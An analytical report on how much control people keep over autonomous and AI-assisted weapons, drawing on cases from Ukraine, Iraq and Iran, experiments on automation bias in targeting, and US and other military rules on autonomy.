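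Interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones, can automate nearly every step and still leave the decision to attack to a person. Chomsky, in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*, reports on one that automates 95% of an interception, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Its developer has tested it in combat near Kharkiv. The operator watches the tracks, selects a target and orders the attack. These tasks may be 5% of the steps, but they include the one that most of the public debate is about. Mistakes are also less dangerous here than on a road, because a Shahed has nobody on board, provided the software does not steer the interceptor into a crewed aircraft.

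### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

At a Ukrainian embassy event in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test in which no person chose the targets. He said a Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front, switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

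Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to look at the area. Their crews reported a couple of dead soldiers and one truck.

Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* notes that Kokhanovskyy supplies the technology and was not at the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably will not, since Ukraine officially prohibits such attacks. There is no video or operator's log, so the evidence that these drones killed these soldiers seems to be the location of the bodies. That is suggestive at best, because artillery and piloted drones also kill people at the front line every day.

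Still, two things make the account more believable than ordinary advertising. Kokhanovskyy admitted that Ukraine never used the method more widely, and he reported a modest result. If one drone hit the truck and two hit the soldiers, the other seven missed, found nothing or struck something already hit. But his other remark, that "everything will be dead", goes well beyond what the piloted drones found.

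The unit had good reasons not to repeat the experiment, since somebody has to verify beforehand that there are no friendly troops or civilians in the area where a drone will attack everything it finds. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily useful. That is plausible, but cost, the official ban or fear of publicity would also explain why the unit stopped.

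### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type, and it flew in a group of about six.

Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They found cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator, and none of the six had transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, so the experts could read its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of objects it should attack.

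From this they reconstructed what the operators did and what the software did. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. As it arrived, the software looked for an object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steered towards it. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching a tank.

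Some parts of this account are much better supported than others. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but it does not show that software chose a target. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing the ground below with stored images in the 1980s. Those missiles flew to places that people had picked. The claim that the Molniya did more than this depends on the code, and the only published analysis of that code comes from Ukrainian experts.

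Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. She did not say that the software's choice of target killed them, and if The Insider's account is right, it did not. By that account, the three people died because operators sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city and it then flew badly. A human pilot might have cleared the building and hit the propane, causing a larger explosion.

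### Does "fully autonomous" fit?

Newspapers used the phrase for both attacks, as in Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Comparing the steps with ordinary terminal guidance makes the differences clearer.

| Step | Terminal guidance with the VGI-9 | The 2024 test, as the supplier tells it | Zaporizhzhia, as investigators tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the place | The crew | The unit chose a section of the front | Operators chose the petrol station |
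| Search and detect | The pilot | Software | Software, on arrival |
| Identify | The pilot | Software found objects; nobody checked whose they were | Software matched objects to types in its code |
| Decide | The crew, for each target | People, once, by launching in this mode | Operators for the station, software for the object |
| Strike | Software; the pilot can correct it while the link lasts | Software; nobody could stop it | Software; nobody could stop it |
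| Assess | The crew, usually through another drone | Crews of piloted drones | No published account |

The human was out of the loop in both attacks, but that does not by itself mean the weapons were fully autonomous. If the supplier is right, people in the 2024 test chose only an area and the software selected every target in it, which would count as full autonomy.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. If the target was the petrol station, operators selected it, and the software only decided where on the site to hit. The drone then resembles a guided missile and is arguably semi-autonomous under the American directive. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it by matching what the camera saw to a general type, which fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The second reading is somewhat better, because a propane tank is a separate object found in many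 places, and a drone that had drifted off course might have attacked one in somebody's yard. But calling the drone "fully autonomous" still obscures the fact that people made the decision that mattered most to the victims.

More attacks of this kind are likely. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing target-selecting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

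### Patriot in 2003

For decades, armies have used weapons that identify their own targets, mainly against missiles and aircraft. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch its missiles either on a crew's command or automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base with two men aboard. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the aircraft appeared to be flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.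 The board found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad, that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, not to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

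People were therefore in the loop for the first shootdown and at most on the loop for the second, and neither arrangement prevented the shootdown. The crew that approved the first shot was looking at a symbol that the same software had put on the screen. A drone pilot who picks out a truck on camera has at least seen the truck, but this advantage shrinks as recognition software marks targets that the pilot cannot make out.

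Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false missiles, compared with nine real ones. This is only an illustration, because not every flight passed within a Patriot's view. The Board wanted better identification and more oversight and control by the operators. It did not conclude that the Patriot should lose its automatic mode, which may be the only defence against a heavy missile attack.

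### Maven and the school in Minab

Decision-support systems leave the firing entirely to people but can influence which targets they choose. Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines imagery and other intelligence and helps staff find and prioritise targets. The United States used Maven in the war it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

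One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. According to press accounts citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

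The known facts don't establish what role the software played. If a database wrongly listed the building as military, analysts could have made the same mistake without any AI. American planners made a similar mistake in 1999, when they relied on outdated maps and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But Maven could also have contributed, for instance by showing an old record beside new ones without indicating its age, or by producing targets faster than people could check them.

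The speed alone does not show how much control people had. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams each working for 12 hours could have spent 36 minutes on every target, and planners may have approved many of the targets weeks before the war. An investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on the school, what they saw, and how often they rejected a proposal, and none of this information is public.

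The human role is clearest in the case with the most deaths. In Minab, as far as anyone has shown, people approved the target and carried out the strike, while in Zaporizhzhia nobody could intervene at the end. Minab is evidence against treating a human decision as a guarantee against such disasters. Blaming the machine also leaves unexplained what the people with the final say were doing.

### The work around the machine

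The engagement cycle leaves out most of what soldiers do to make an attack possible. One example is Ukraine's Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS reports that a long-range strike drone's route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, which steer it around air defences. Before a mission, one Lyutyi operator receives a 15-to-20-page document from analysts he has never met, with satellite images, radar data and a minute-by-minute plan. He then flies the final approach largely by hand, to a target that may be over 1,250 kilometres away.

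Software needs similar attention. Fitting the ZIR module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because engineers adjust each design by hand. After Russian jamming defeated an early model from the American drone maker Skydio, its staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine over two years while developing the successor. Another American company, Shield AI, sent engineers into the field to support a reconnaissance drone that found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces then hit with rockets. Guidance software has made piloting easier to learn, but it has also created jobs for people who don't fly the drones.

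People also have to carry the drones forward, charge batteries, attach explosives and repair the drones that return. Ground robots are beginning to take over the carrying. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the robots deliver supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines and attack positions, but are still experimental. The last stretch to the front is the hardest, because the enemy can see nearly everything that moves there and radio links fail.

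### A position taken without infantry

In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers there surrendered, and Ukraine lost no soldiers, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Zelenskyy said that Ukraine's ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year.

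This is a change from the attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, after which the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines instead of holding the ground. If the newer account is accurate, soldiers can now lose ground to an enemy who sends no infantry into the assault.

It is much weaker evidence of autonomy. The Decoder warns against assuming that these robots depended less on remote control than those at Lyptsi. The number of missions is not evidence of autonomy either, because it combines every kind of task and does not show who was steering. Remote control moves soldiers out of danger but does not reduce the number of decisions they make.

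Handling prisoners still requires people. A drone can induce a soldier to surrender and show him which way to walk, but someone must then search him, treat his wounds, guard him and feed him. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who said he had seen only drones on the battlefield. He said of the Ukrainian soldiers, "I saw them only when I surrendered."

Holding the ground afterwards takes more people than capturing it. Robots can watch a trench and fire from it, but their batteries run down, their tracks jam in the mud, and an enemy who cuts the control link may walk past them. It is unclear from Zelenskyy's announcement whether infantry later moved into the position, which would be the most useful fact to know about the operation.

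These weapons are even less suited to controlling a population. An army that occupies a town has to run checkpoints, search houses, enforce a curfew and arrest particular people without killing them. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, found in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that efforts to secure and control a population had often needed 20 or more soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. At 20 per 1,000, a town of 50,000 would need about 1,000 soldiers and police. Cameras and drones could reduce this number by doing much of the watching. But an attack drone can only threaten or strike, so it is little help in deciding whether a man at a checkpoint is lying. Needing so many people also limits those in command, because soldiers and police can refuse an order to act against civilians.

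### What secrecy and interested sources hide

Almost all of these accounts come from sources with a stake in the subject, and their interests differ. Manufacturers gain when buyers believe that their products need no pilot. LB.ua's expert on the future of autonomous drones, for example, is the communications director of The Fourth Law, one such manufacturer. Ukraine's government gains from showing allies that its drones are advanced, but also that a person always decides, and it has a strong incentive to describe Russian drones as the ones without human control.

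Bondar, whose study supplies many of the figures on Ukraine, once worked in the country's defence ministry, which gave her access to people who would not have spoken to others. She told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that full autonomy was far from deployment and that her military contacts found press reports of killer robots exaggerated. But her hit rates come from the same circle of officers and companies. Several interviewees agreed on the figures, though their agreement is weaker evidence if they had heard them from one another.

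Much of the information needed to determine how much control people still have over these weapons is secret for good military reasons. Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS how operators stay in contact with long-range drones during the final approach. An enemy who knew could jam the link, but without this information outsiders cannot tell whether a person could still call off the strike.

Small Wars Journal points out that weapons operating without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. An army can then deny an unlawful strike more easily, but it also loses the means to find out why its own weapon hit the wrong target. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could reconstruct the attack only because wreckage survived and the Russians had left the computer unencrypted, a mistake they can easily correct.

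The largest gap in the field evidence is data on errors. The published figures count hits, flights and missions, and the videos armies release mostly show successes. Neither side has published how often a drone locked onto a target switched to another object, how often a pilot noticed and corrected it, or how many of the targets proposed by software turned out to be civilian. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate how many wrong strikes human approval prevents in combat.

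## Laboratory evidence: how well people supervise automated targeting

Researchers can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes by having it give them bad advice. Most of these experiments use simple pictures and put nobody in danger. They also mostly test people "in the loop", where the machine needs their approval to act, rather than "on the loop", where it acts unless they stop it.

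### How supervision fails

Automation bias causes errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a truck. It also causes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject sound machine advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards the ship. That seems closer to misreading a screen under stress than to distrusting a computer, but in either case the crew made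 the outcome worse.

People can also lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with a computer adviser that eventually failed. Those who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide without it. Air France flight 447 is a well-known example from outside the laboratory. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, suddenly in charge, misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and held it in a stall until it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

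An operator may also not know about targets or options that the software has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a commander's choices before she knows a choice has been made. If software shows her five possible targets and omits a better sixth, she will not find the sixth by checking the five carefully.

### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Horowitz and Kahn preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

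Participants had to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and they randomized whether its advice was right.

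Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how readily they deferred, because they had little reason to change an answer when the adviser agreed. The advice was random and there were only two options, so the adviser disagreed about half the time, and participants may have deferred in as many as 46% of those rounds. They deferred more to advisers described as well tested. Among those advisers, they followed the human slightly more often than the AI, but among advisers described as still in testing, they followed the AI more often.

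Horowitz and Kahn also predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, those who know a little may overrate it, and those who know a lot have seen its limits. The results fitted this pattern. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the most.

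This curve counts a change to the right answer the same as a change to the wrong one, so it measures reliance, which is not always over-reliance. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people also depends on a small group, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether a skilled observer would defer to a machine.

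### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the decision feel more serious by reminding participants that a mistake could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

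The robot said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
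| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people were less accurate than random guessing after the robot contradicted them. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed 68% of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine displayed a different answer as text.

Participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* found similar trust in AI among people asked to pick out a terrorist. When told which suspect an AI had chosen, 35% chose the same one, whereas nobody chose that suspect when they weren't told. One participant explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie".

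Deferring to the random robot was more reasonable than it seems. Participants in the first experiment were initially right 72% of the time and never learned which answers were correct. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with them on four or five of the 12 trials, while the random one disagreed on about six, a difference few people would notice. Participants were also relying on their memory of a brief image, whereas a drone pilot with a working video link can look again.

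Still, a human check adds little if people defer to the software this readily. In the earlier example of a drone over a road, if the checker rejects only 20% of the targets the software flags wrongly, about 51% of approved targets are correct, which is little better than the software alone.

### Soldiers and officer cadets

Three recent experiments with military participants partly support the objection that students at a screen are a poor substitute for a trained crew with time to think and its own sources of information.

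In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country experiment, using rounds in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%.

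The cadets' advantage may be even larger than this, because wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often during practice (77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public). But the cadets followed bad advice only 20 times in total, so the estimate is uncertain. The comparison also does not show that military training made the difference, because West Point selects its students, the cadets volunteered for the test, and the public had taken it three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

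The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues regard as a sign of good judgment. However, the descriptions were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. An army that exaggerated its software's test results could easily mislead such officers.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figures appear to include trials in which participants had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change.

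*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers had supplied the information, but that more detailed information closed this gap.

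This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a computer more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they check targets well. People can be warier of a machine than of a human analyst and still approve too many bad targets from both. Press reports described Israeli operators in Gaza approving targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick approvals were probably wrong, and that the important factor was how much uncertainty commanders would accept. If so, a careful operator could follow the rules and still approve many wrong targets.

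The Australian experiment let participants see the scene for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 trainee officers watched video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot with a remotely controlled gun. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

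The labels made no statistically significant difference, even after the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for a second group. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the trainees trusted what they saw in the footage over the labels. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong. But only 27 people saw the blurred footage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

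Trainees sometimes made mistakes when they relied on what they saw. In some clips the person was holding an oddly shaped camera, which many trainees apparently mistook for a rifle. When the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers estimated that trainees correctly held their fire only 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions, so trainees might still have fired even if the software had recognised the camera.

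### When people trust their own eyes

Professional training alone does not prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

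These radiologists were trained and could study the image themselves, yet many still deferred to the machine. The Australian trainees could see a person holding an object, which probably felt much less ambiguous than a faint shadow on a mammogram. Confidence also mattered in the simulated drone strikes. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

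Independent information therefore seems to help when it is clear enough that people feel sure of what they see. Pilots have the least of it when the software marks vehicles too far away to make out, which is also when they most need the software's help.

However, people can be more confident when they are less accurate. The Australian trainees made more mistakes with blurred footage than with clear footage, but were more confident. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes people searching for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert, and when they were tired they became more confident in their false alarms. Tiredness is normal in war, so a crew may check targets less well at the front than in a laboratory.

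There is less evidence that extra time helps. People in the nine-country experiment changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed both in time and in how much of the aircraft was visible. None of these experiments gave experienced combat crews independent intelligence and then wrong targets under realistic pressure. That would be the fairest test of the reply, and armies are better placed to run it than universities.

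### Remedies for over-reliance

Training is the most popular remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging, but the curve from the nine-country study suggests that a short introduction to AI could give people who distrust it just enough knowledge to overrate it. Training would probably work better if it included practice at catching the particular system's mistakes.

Another approach is to show people why the software made a recommendation. More detail made Israeli personnel as willing to approve strikes recommended by the machine as those recommended by human officers. This helps only if the recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. Information the operator can check, such as the date of the satellite image used to identify a target, is more useful.

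Software can also show its uncertainty, for instance as a percentage beside each vehicle. None of the targeting experiments described here tested this directly. The closest they came was describing the adviser as well tested or still in testing. Like those descriptions, a percentage could mislead people if it did not match how often the software was right.

People might supervise a machine better if they gave their own judgment before seeing its advice, because they would already have formed an opinion. The aircraft test and the simulated drone strikes cannot show whether this order helps, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Participants in both always answered first, and many still deferred to the machine.

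Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further by requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or by showing it only when the operator asks. They point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced over-reliance on AI when people planned healthy meals. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Soldiers may dislike such delays even more, since armies buy targeting software largely to save time.

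Switching off a faulty system may not undo its influence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors after the researchers took it away.

Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. Armies could similarly plant false targets in exercises to keep operators alert and measure how many wrong recommendations each crew approves.

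### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame even though she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand after years of automation.

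In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber failed to recognise a woman crossing a road in Arizona and killed her. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

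An officer who approves targets all day might see only what the software shows her, with a few seconds for each decision and no way to check, yet her name would be on every approval. The experiments suggest that many people would defer to the machine under these conditions, which makes her errors partly predictable. If her superiors treat each error as a personal failing, they have less reason to change the screen, the workload or the software.

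Operators can also use the machine to excuse themselves. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less guilt about a decision because they can share responsibility with the system or with whoever authorised it. An operator might therefore check less carefully and still take all the blame afterwards.

Elish's argument rests on case studies, so it does not establish how often this happens. It also does not apply to every operator. A pilot who can see the target clearly and has time to refuse has real control and should answer for the strike. Responsibility is harder to assign when an organisation keeps a person in the loop but does not give her the means to disagree.

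## Documentary evidence: what military rules and the law require of people

Whether an operator can refuse a machine's recommendation depends partly on rules her government wrote before the attack. Those rules, and the laws of war behind them, also record why governments want a human operator. The most detailed public rule is American, and many people, including some senior officers, think it requires more than it does.

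### The American directive, step by step

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs the design, purchase, testing and use of armed autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not apply to cyber weapons, to unarmed vehicles or to munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Every weapon the rules cover must allow appropriate human judgment, among other general conditions. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions she performs, which the machine performs, and how to switch functions on and off.

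Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, in this order:

1. The military service decides whether the intended use falls under an exemption and documents its answer.
2. If there is no exemption, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review.
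3. Three officials must approve it again before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. By then the service needs test results, trained operators and a finished legal review, where plans were enough before.
4. If someone later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment, the weapon needs both approvals again.

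The exemptions depend on what the weapon will attack and why.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that strikes only targets an operator has selected | No |
| The same drone with an added mode for selecting its own targets | Yes |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from a volley of missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from attacking drones | No |
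| Supervised gun that protects a base by firing at people | Yes |
| Autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy equipment without destroying it | No |
| Drone that hunts for enemy radars by itself | Yes |

Any autonomous weapon meant to attack people therefore needs the review, even for defence, because the exemptions cover only attacks on equipment.

In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the general requirement for human judgment or the services' separate duty to have lawyers review each weapon. But outsiders may never learn of a waiver. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* criticises the lack of transparency. AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days,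 although part of the explanation could be classified.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop or ban any type of autonomous weapon. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the 2012 version either, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-spotting experiment, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that his office left the phrase out on purpose.

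Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile, used where jamming has cut all communications. A commander authorises force, a pilot launches the missile, and the missile then finds an enemy aircraft with image-recognition software, with nobody able to call it back. Horowitz regards the commander's and pilot's decisions as enough human judgment, and compares them to the decisions behind existing radar-guided missiles. He would also allow an uncrewed aircraft to hunt enemy bombers on a commander's orders, once it had passed testing. He thinks an autonomous tank would need much closer oversight because it could meet many different targets and situations.

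Horowitz is defending his own office's work, but the directive's text supports him. According to Just Security, however, the directive shows that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and there are no known reports to the contrary. Both could be right, because the directive allows such weapons if senior officials approve them, and perhaps nobody has yet approved one.

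The American government has chosen a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using them.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that week that the deadline was about to expire. No new text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it. A 2023 law requires it to notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, but that notice need not be public.

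The memorandum gives little indication of how an update would affect human control. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean shorter reviews. It also requires AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch.

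A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Senators Coons and Reed (2026) proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for review and verification into law. The senators' concern is reasonable, since the department can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress.

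Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to buy and use far more drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should start operating by October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about making cheap unmanned systems quickly and does not mention human judgment.

The American doctrine for choosing targets may have changed more. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of Western press reports, describes a revised version in which people still initiate actions, but systems are expected to do so later under human control. The doctrine itself would be much better evidence than this summary.

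### Ukraine, Britain, China and Russia

Ukraine's official ban on fully autonomous lethal strikes is stricter than the American directive. It is unclear, for example, whether the ban covers a drone that chooses one truck from a convoy after an operator has marked the convoy. If the supplier's account of the 2024 test is true, at least one unit launched drones that the ban, as officials describe it, forbids.

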